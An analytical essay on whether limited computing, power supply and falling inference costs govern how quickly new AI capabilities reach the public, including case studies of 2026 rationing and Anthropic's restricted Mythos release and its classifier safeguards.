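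A large data centre needs electricity and the power lines, substations and transformers to deliver it. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, developers wait up to seven years for an electricity supply, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, reports that transformers now take four or five years to arrive, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. China is the largest producer of such equipment.

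NYU DRI adds that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellations. This figure doesn't separate short delays from cancellations. Meanwhile, construction spending through April reached $49.5 billion, nearly four times the pace of the year before, so builders were adding capacity quickly while falling behind their plans.

Political decisions can also interrupt supply. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main grid. The grid's operator, ERCOT, immediately stopped its first group study of large power users and stopped allowing data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

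*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the August order could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centres and cost developers up to $15 billion. The delayed capacity would be well above the 30 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. However, many projects waiting for a grid connection will never be built. Requests in ERCOT's queue total more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand its grid has met. Applicants must now disclose whether they have made the same request elsewhere in Texas. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from its first study and gave 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, conditional places in its top tier.

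Permitting resumed on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. The pause may then continue for political reasons. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws.

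A pause like this lowers supply for a while. If Texas returned to its old pace afterwards, projects there would be late by roughly the length of the pause, and growth would then continue as before. The effect would last longer if developers abandoned their projects or other states followed Texas, because fewer sites would be under construction each year.

### Whether power is a hard limit or a cost

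CSIS takes the strongest position among sources that treat electricity as the main limit. It describes access to advanced chips as a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity to run the chips they already have. If so, doubling a chip factory's output would not increase serving capacity until the grid could supply more electricity. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* reports a similar conclusion from surveys of cloud companies, utilities and equipment suppliers. But Bloom Energy, which conducted the surveys, sells equipment that generates electricity on site, so it benefits if customers stop relying on the grid.

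*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) accepts that energy is the bottleneck but argues that America already has enough electricity and struggles to deliver it to data centres. On this view, faster approvals and new lines could free up a good deal of capacity before any new power stations are built.

Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The best argument is that electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $30 billion, including about $20 billion for chips, and cited an Epoch AI estimate of about $3.5 billion for a gas power plant to run it. These figures are a few years old, but they suggest that a company could avoid the grid by spending about 12 per cent more, or less than 25 per cent more if the plant cost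 twice as much.

Waiting for power is also expensive. Google says that servers generally have a useful life of six years. At that rate, leaving $20 billion of chips unplugged for a year would waste about $3.3 billion, nearly the price of the gas plant. A developer with chips on order and paying customers could therefore afford an inefficient source of electricity if it were available sooner. xAI did this in Memphis by renting mobile gas generators. IFP, a technology policy think tank, considers generating power on site the most practical way to build five-gigawatt sites in America within five years, though it also calls new power capacity the main technological barrier to building them.

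But generators also have long lead times. Buyers of large gas turbines already faced waits of several years in 2025, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. A company can move up the queue by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole cannot install more turbines than manufacturers make. High prices should relieve the shortage by bringing more factories, smaller engines and other power sources into use, but this would take years.

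Generating power on site doesn't exempt a project from state control either. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the August order might not apply to data centres that never connect to ERCOT's grid. The September order was harder to avoid because gas generators need air-pollution permits. Still, Kern finds that the projects going ahead in Texas tend to have their own power and a committed customer, such as the gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. The first data centre to get a permit after the freeze appears to have been SpaceX's $24 billion project at Starbase.

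So far, limited electricity supply has raised costs and delayed many projects, but it has not capped the industry's total computing. Power at the largest site has kept doubling every ten months. The evidence fits a limit on how fast computing can grow much better than a limit on its total amount, but the argument that computing will delay wide deployment requires only a limit on growth.

### Why growth itself might slow

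Epoch AI argues that each further increase in computing will take longer than the last, even if no link in the chain fails. The argument depends on how investors behave. Nobody knows how much money a system a thousand times larger would make, so investors are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They are more likely to fund a moderate expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next. As expansions grow, developers have to start further back in the supply chain, as Epoch AI's estimates show:

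| What a developer mainly has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

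Epoch AI derives its rule of about one extra year for each tenfold increase from these figures. It applies the rule to OpenAI, which in 2025 had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

The second date looks surprisingly late, because growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. A delay of one year for each would only move the date to 2032. But the delays accumulate if investors wait for the results of each expansion before paying for the next. Suppose each 2.2-fold expansion takes one year plus all the extra lead time added so far. The first takes a year, the second 1.34 years and the third 1.68 years, because every 2.2-fold increase adds about a third of a year to the lead time. This reproduces Epoch AI's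 dates closely:

| Value of the computing stock | Constant 2.2-fold growth | With lengthening lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

In this projection, growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.4-fold by the early 2030s. If growth in the computing available to customers slowed as much, a capability that needed ten times today's supply would take nearly seven years to spread instead of two or three. Lengthening lead times are therefore the strongest reason to think a computing shortage could delay a capability's spread for a long time.

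The result depends heavily on the assumption that each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times. Epoch AI concedes that it might add only four months, in which case the same calculation gives a trillion dollars' worth by early 2032. Companies willing to pay more can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days.

Whether investors really wait matters even more, because a factory that takes five years to build doesn't slow growth if its owner starts another one every year. Companies have ordered far ahead. Fitzgerald reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times what it expected to invest that year. SK Hynix's customers have signed contracts for 2027 and 2028 without knowing what the computing will earn. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in one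 day in October, after its results showed heavy spending and disappointing profits. If shareholders keep reacting like that, companies may start to wait.

The leading AI developers can also keep increasing their computing faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their share rose from 25 to 50 per cent over two years while the world's computing grew 2.5-fold a year, their computing would grow about 3.5-fold a year. After that, they could double their share only once more, and then their computing could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

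## How long a costly capability takes to become affordable

New chips are one way to bring a capability to more people. The capability can also become cheaper, because each task needs less computing or because computing costs less. Suppose a task costs K times what a mass market will pay for it, and its cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is K/r^t times the acceptable price, so it reaches that price when r^t equals K. The wait in years is therefore

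$$t = \frac{\ln K}{\ln r}$$

If an AI system can do a job for $1,000 and most customers would pay $1, K is 1,000.

| Cost relative to what people will pay | Wait if cost falls 5-fold a year | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

The wait is most sensitive to r when r is small. If K is 1,000, raising r from 5 to 10 shortens the wait by 1.3 years, and raising it from 10 to 50 shortens it by another 1.2 years. Lowering r from 5 to 2 adds almost six years. Errors in K matter less. If the job really costs $10,000, the wait at r = 10 is one year longer. The wait therefore depends mostly on r, and published estimates of r range from less than 2 to 900.

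### Why estimates of the fall disagree

The estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and the fastest falls were so recent that Epoch AI doubted they would last. The price per token also doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a model needs. A reasoning model that costs half as much per token but generates ten times as many tokens is five times as expensive to use.

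Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used, which gives the cost of running a whole benchmark. For a given score, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate is 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. It is 4.7-fold on a test of software repairs, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. The cost fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

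Epoch AI's newest estimate, in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), also counts the cost of the whole task. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter from 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall using the kind of method a statistical agency might apply to computers. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model to estimate how the price per token at a given capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. It fell by about 40 per cent a year, which makes r only 1.7, and did not fall at all in the last seven months. The resulting price index counts an expensive model that few people buy as much as a cheap one that many use. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, a version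 of the index fell about 7-fold a year without weights and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its token usage.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what a customer wants to know. Zhu reported a result in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it in November 2026. The revised paper calculates a price index in three ways. Two show the price rising, by about 36 and 120 per cent a year, and one shows it falling by about 38 per cent. All three are compatible with no change. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, so the index could not reflect models becoming more or less wordy.

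| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in cost | Wait if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | 1.0 to 3.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Zhu, per token | List prices of models on sale, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 13.5 years |
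| Zhu, per task | The same, multiplied by tokens used | Direction unknown | No answer |

Someone who wants a particular capability needs only the cheapest system that provides it, so Gundlach's and Roodman's estimates fit the formula best. They suggest a range of about 5 to 13. Zhu's data give some reason to expect a longer wait, because even the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. The cost of a task could have fallen faster if newer models needed fewer tokens, but Zhu's data can't show whether it did.

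The rate isn't constant either. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of the Epoch AI report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives a fall of 66 per cent a quarter at first, slowing to 32 per cent after two years, or about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. If the slowdown depends on how long ago a capability first appeared, new capabilities will still get cheaper quickly at first. If the rate then slows steadily over two years and stays at 32 per cent a quarter, the wait is 2.7 years for K = 1,000, the same as with a constant 13-fold fall a year, and 4.2 years instead of 3.6 for K = 10,000. If costs are instead falling more slowly for every capability as the years pass, the slower rate applies from the start, and K = 1,000 takes about four and a half years.

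### Chips, algorithms and distillation

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used a similar figure to divide the 5.3-fold yearly fall on GPQA Diamond into factors of about 1.4 from cheaper hardware, about 3.2 from better algorithms and about 1.15 from competition. They estimated the effect of competition by comparing all models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Any company with chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so no seller can charge much more than the model costs to run.

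"Algorithms" here covers everything that lets a model do the same task with less arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.6 use only some of their weights for each token. Better training data can make a small model as good as an older large one. A developer can also train a small model for longer than would make sense if training were the only cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that reducing the computing needed to run a model tenfold requires ten to a hundred times as much computing to train it. This is worthwhile for a model that will answer billions of questions.

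AI has seen gains of similar size before. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard by 97.7 per cent, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later estimate is that the requirement halves every nine months, or falls about 2.5-fold a year. These figures are for training, but they are not far below the threefold estimate for running language models.

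Distillation is the most direct way to make a new capability cheap. A developer has a large model solve many problems and write out its reasoning, then trains a smaller model to predict that text token by token. The small model learns from worked examples of a method that the large model may have needed much trial and error to find. Suppose each of the large model's answers costs $1 and the developer collects a million of them. If the small model can then answer for 2 cents, the savings cover the $1 million after roughly another million answers.

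Distillation doesn't copy everything, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that a model with too few weights probably can't be a good general agent however it is trained. Distilled models also tend to do particularly well on benchmarks. Almost every estimate of r uses benchmarks, so the cost of dependable work may be falling more slowly than estimated.

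These causes affect the chip shortage differently. A price cut that only reduces profit leaves the chips just as busy per task, while a better algorithm frees some of them for other customers. If better algorithms cut the computing per task by a factor of a each year, the earlier formula for the wait, with its shortfall R and supply growth g, becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

Cheaper or faster chips don't belong in *a*, because *g* already includes them. The table uses two rates of supply growth from the analysis of chips and power, with and without a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.

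| Computing needed, relative to what is available | Supply growth | Wait without better algorithms | Wait with a threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 times | 1.4-fold a year | 6.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 times | 2.5-fold a year | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 times | 1.4-fold a year | 13.7 years | 3.2 years |

Better algorithms matter most when supply grows slowly. If long lead times cut supply growth to 1.4-fold a year, a capability that needs a hundred times the available computing would take about fourteen years to spread without better algorithms and about three with them. The estimate of *a*, the factor by which better algorithms reduce the computing needed each year, is uncertain. Its 90 per cent interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.8, and at 1.5 the capability would take a little over six years to spread. The calculation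 also assumes that the developer uses the freed chips for this capability and not for something newer.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models provide a separate check on how long a new capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, scored 153.5. But the interval around Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so the lag for any one model is quite uncertain.

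The lag also appears to be shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods, each beginning with a new kind of model from a leading company. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period, which began with better agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the time to catch up has halved with each period, though three periods are limited evidence of a trend.

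Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short, because developers can train their models on similar tasks. The open model Kimi K3 is ahead of Claude Fable 5 by Cloutier and colleagues' own scores, yet they and their co-workers still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software and partly to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

The release of an open model can lower prices suddenly. Zhu attributes about a third of the fall in the index in February 2025 to a single model, DeepSeek-R1. A capability that is too expensive one month may therefore be affordable the next, although the formula describes a smooth decline. The prices of models already on sale hardly moved that month, so customers must switch models to benefit from such a drop.

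An open model that matches a closed model's score may still be expensive to run, because it uses many tokens or because it has a trillion weights and needs expensive hardware. One estimate is that open models cost 90 per cent less than equally capable closed ones. If so, their arrival divides K by ten. A K of 1,000 would fall to 100, and closing the remaining gap would take another two years at r = 10.

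### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Toby Ord gives a reason to expect the first very capable systems to be expensive to run. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more text with more computing, a cost that is spread over every later use. They now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord argues that this works mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which the customer has to pay for with each use.

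Whether an improvement comes from extra training or from extra reasoning on each task matters most for a popular product. Suppose a developer spends an extra $1 billion on training. That adds 10 cents to the cost of each task if the model does ten billion tasks, or 1 cent if it does a hundred billion. If the improvement instead needs $5 of extra reasoning per task, each task costs $5 more however many people use the model.

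Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. His main evidence is a chart of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. That is roughly half the gain, so matching the gain from reasoning would take two successive 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times as much.

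Gundlach and colleagues found some independent evidence that developers have been making progress by spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, models improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test stayed fixed. The effect was much smaller in software repairs, where the best models improved 12 per cent faster than the cost-adjusted trend, and in competition mathematics, where they improved 14 per cent faster.

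In February 2026, Epoch AI accepted that longer reasoning can be a large cost at first but disputed how long it stays that way. Ord had looked at what leading models cost when they were new, which leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. Epoch AI estimated that the price falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If rebuilding a complex economic model's web interface cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

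Epoch AI was also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and because a better training method can change the slope. It cited one study in which an improved method produced more than twice the slope of an older one, though with far less computing than OpenAI uses. It added that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of training costs.

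In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research questions how people interpret rising AI bills, because a bill can rise either when a model spends more on the same task or when it takes on a larger one. People also charge more for a week's work than for an hour's. Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3 per cent as much as a human on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share has not grown as models have improved.

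On that estimate, K depends heavily on who is paying. A 12-hour job at $100 an hour costs $1,200 if a person does it and about $36 for one attempt by a model. If each attempt has an even chance of success, a customer needs two on average, which cost $72 plus the cost of checking the results. An employer who would otherwise pay $1,200 can already afford this, but $72 is a lot for someone who pays $20 a month for a subscription and would never have hired a professional.

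### Testing the dispute on two exams and a proof

OpenAI's o3 models are the kind that worried Ord, because much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning and long reasoning. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that an o3 model released on 31 January 2025 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. (Epoch AI's list of models gives that date for the smaller o3-mini and April for o3 itself.) By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calculates that the price fell about 725-fold in under 18 months.

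If the price had fallen five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's rule predicts, it would have been 1 to 3 cents after 18 months, at least 20 times the actual price. So the cost of reaching this score fell even faster than Ord's critics expected. But GPQA Diamond is close to the best case for falling costs, because it is a public multiple-choice exam, and a small model can do well on it if its training data include many similar questions.

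The cost of reaching a given score fell more slowly on FrontierMath, a harder test. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025, and that GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match it in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the newer model must have cost nearly three times as much per token. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range. The drop in tokens is also evidence that a skill learned through long reasoning won't always need long reasoning.

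Neither exam is much evidence about tasks that cost hundreds of dollars today. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest proof of Erdős's conjecture on sets with distinct subset sums cost $405. If a mass market would pay $4 for such work, K is about 100. The price would reach $4 between mid-2028 and late 2029 at the rates from Gundlach and colleagues and from Roodman, but would take nine years at Zhu's per-token rate. Nobody has measured r on problems this hard, and this K is too low because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

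This evidence supports Epoch AI's claim about a fixed level of ability, at least where benchmarks can measure it. Ord's argument holds better for the newest models, whose users pay for long reasoning before anyone has had time to make it cheaper. The exam results do not establish how efficient reinforcement learning is, because OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.2 and Luna in other ways.

### Why the newest capability can stay scarce

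Cheaper tokens can increase total demand for chips, just as more efficient steam engines led to more coal burning. People find uses that were not worth the old price, such as having an agent check its own work ten times or read every document a company produces. On the earlier estimate that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by 12 to 18 per cent, cutting the price to a tenth would raise use about 12- to 37-fold. If the lower price came entirely from needing less computing, total computing would still grow about 1.2- to 3.7-fold. If it came entirely from lower profit margins, computing would have to grow as much as use.

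Expected price cuts can also delay demand. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a customer should adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is weeks or months away. A company that postpones a large project leaves some chips free in the meantime.

Developers spend much of each saving on building models that are more capable and use more computation per task. Gundlach and colleagues describe a case in which the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next small improvement in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best available result costs ten times as much as before. They found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell.

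These two trends together determine how quickly the public's AI improves. If the cost of the newest capability rises by a factor of s each year, each new generation starts with a higher K and takes longer to become affordable. The level that a mass market can afford then advances at a fraction of the pace of the best models:

$$\frac{\ln r}{\ln r + \ln s}$$

With r = 10 and s = 3, the fraction is about two thirds, so in three years the public would get two years' worth of progress. With s = 18, it would get a little over one year's worth. In both cases, the public's AI would improve every year but fall further behind the best AI.

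The cost of the newest capability can't keep rising like this for long, because even rich customers would eventually find the answers too expensive. Developers would then have to make new capabilities cheaper before anyone would buy them. If the starting cost stopped rising and r stayed the same, the public's AI would remain a fixed number of years behind the best models. With K at 100 and r at 10, the lag would be two years.

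Expensive runs can show early which capabilities will become affordable. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* treats the combination of costly gains and falling prices as a challenge for people who test AI. At r = 10, a tester who spends a hundred times what ordinary users would pay can see roughly what those users will be able to afford in two years, which a tester with an ordinary user's budget would miss.

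## What has held models back: computing, safety or commercial advantage

New chips and falling costs bring a capability to the public sooner only if limited computing is holding it back. Developers announced enough delays and restrictions in 2026 to check, case by case, whether computing was the limiting factor. The developer's explanation is the natural place to start, but companies choose which reasons to publish, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to attract investors that year.

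### The shortage of spring 2026

In early 2026, demand for AI agents grew faster than developers could find chips. Traffic through OpenAI's programming interface rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 3.3-fold in little more than three months, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models for users takes about a year to grow that much. By April, renting one of Nvidia's newest chips cost 48 per cent more than it had two months earlier.

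Anthropic's customers noticed the shortage mostly as outages. Its programming interface worked 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard for cloud services, 99.99 per cent, allows 13 minutes of downtime. Retool, a software company, switched its agent product to an OpenAI model even though its chief executive thought Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was better. In late March, Anthropic also began limiting how many tokens customers could use on weekday mornings, Pacific time. One user complained of reaching the limit in 45 minutes.

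Other companies also rationed use of their AI tools. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, in April, and that the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas. OpenAI started charging businesses by the token for Codex.

These measures all rationed models that were already on sale. More chips would have meant fewer outages and higher limits, so computing was the binding constraint on how much people could use those models. Examples of new capabilities that the chip shortage delayed are much harder to find.

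The closest case is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI announced that it would close the app on 26 April and the programming interface in September, partly to free chips for coding and business products based on a new model. If other developers make the same choice, a chip shortage will mainly affect heavy users and older, less profitable products, and will affect the newest model last.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company was not pursuing some things because it lacked enough computing power. Outsiders don't know what those things were, so they can't tell whether the shortage kept a stronger model from the public or only a product such as another video app.

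In August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had better models it lacked the capacity to offer. This is still the clearest statement by a developer that a shortage of chips held back a stronger model. But he said it just after a launch that he admitted had gone badly, when it helped OpenAI to say it had something better. At least one OpenAI model unreleased that month, the one that did well on olympiad problems, may have needed more testing regardless of computing capacity. If Altman was right, OpenAI should have released the models he meant as its capacity grew, but outsiders cannot check this because they don't know which models those were.

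### Whether the shortage has eased

Rationing continued after the spring. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Customers who paid by the token could use it without restriction from the first day. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost until 22 June, but would then have to buy credits. Anthropic said it would extend this period if capacity allowed, and would make the model a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity.

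By Anthropic's account, a shortage of computing capacity delayed Fable 5's inclusion in subscriptions. More chips would have given subscribers a flat price sooner, but they would not have brought the release forward, because anyone willing to pay $50 per million output tokens could already use the model.

OpenAI had a similar problem in September. A week after launching GPT-6 Astra, it stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month Pro plan while it added capacity, though it had expanded its computing 9.5-fold since 2023, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that he had not seen such demand before, even in earlier periods of very steep growth. New customers lost only the option of heavy use at a fixed price. Business Today's *OpenAI pauses $200 Pro subscriptions* notes that they could still get Astra through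 a cheaper plan or the programming interface, and that existing Pro customers kept full access.

Some European businesses faced another obstacle besides the supply of chips. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, points out that Astra had no EU data zone, an arrangement for keeping customers' data within the European Union. A company that needed one could not have used Astra however many chips OpenAI had in America.

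By November, OpenAI seemed to be under less pressure to find computing for its best model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the first Astra, and that ordinary Plus subscribers had access. A company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to cut its price, unless competitors force it to or each task now needs fewer chips. InfoCity also reports that the new model beat the old one on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost. If cost reflects chip time, OpenAI could serve about three times as many such tasks with the same chips. But the shortage had not ended everywhere, since Microsoft's finance chief had told analysts weeks earlier that demand still exceeded supply.

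### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

The most disputed case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at the height of the shortage. Anthropic offered it through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* rather than putting it on general sale. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations.

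Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was too good at breaking into computers. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to fix them before attackers could use a similar model. The company hoped to offer everyone the same level of ability once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. According to LLM Stats, a site that compares models, Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this restriction. The decision was therefore the company's own judgement, and outsiders could not check it against a rule.

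OpenAI suggested another reason that week in a memo to investors, which Ghaffary saw and reported in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*. The company wrote that "compute is now a product constraint" and cited a report by the analyst Ben Thompson suggesting that a lack of computing may have influenced the decision on Mythos. The memo adds little evidence of its own, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same investors and relied on an outside analyst. Asked for comment, Anthropic sent an earlier statement about a large purchase of computing, which did not address Mythos. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic has said elsewhere its motive was purely safety. Lee adds that some outside analysis had found the model less fearsome than Anthropic claimed, which strengthened the sceptics' case.

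The prices are better evidence for the sceptics' view than the memo is. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. If it also used five times as much computing per token, and customers had moved a quarter of their Opus use to it, Anthropic would have needed twice as much computing for the same number of tokens. At the time, Anthropic could not keep even Opus running reliably.

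Project Glasswing needed far less computing. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for it, enough for 800 billion output tokens or 4 trillion input tokens at list price. OpenAI's API was handling that many tokens in one to four and a half hours.

Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months later, on 9 June. By then it had built new safeguards, and the price had fallen to $10 and $50, so both possible obstacles had shrunk. At twice Opus 4.6's computing per token instead of five times, shifting the same quarter of customers' use would have required only 25 per cent more computing. The release date therefore doesn't show which obstacle mattered. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, which gave the company a commercial reason to have an impressive product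 on the market.

Other evidence favours Anthropic's explanation. A company that is only short of chips can ration a model by price, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 when it required subscribers to buy credits. But Anthropic chose customers for Mythos Preview by their role in defending software, when it could have sold access by the token to anyone willing to pay $125 or a higher price. It has also kept the most dangerous abilities restricted since the price fell.

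Most likely, the need for safeguards is what delayed selling Mythos-level ability by the token, and limited computing would have been the main obstacle to including it in subscriptions. This assumes that Anthropic built the safeguards as fast as it could. If it felt no hurry because it lacked the chips to serve the model anyway, the shortage would have indirectly caused part of the delay. Internal records of when the safeguards passed their tests and when enough chips became available could settle the matter.

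### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and reserves Mythos 5 for vetted organisations, but both use the same underlying model. The difference is the classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests to Fable 5. If a request seems to involve cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model through distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the safeguards as a way to stop everyday programmers from using the model to hack infrastructure.

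Some users lost more than the share of sessions suggests. Anthropic made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner, and at launch it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A biologist who bought Fable 5 therefore got the older model for most work questions, while a programmer got nearly all of the new model's ability. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

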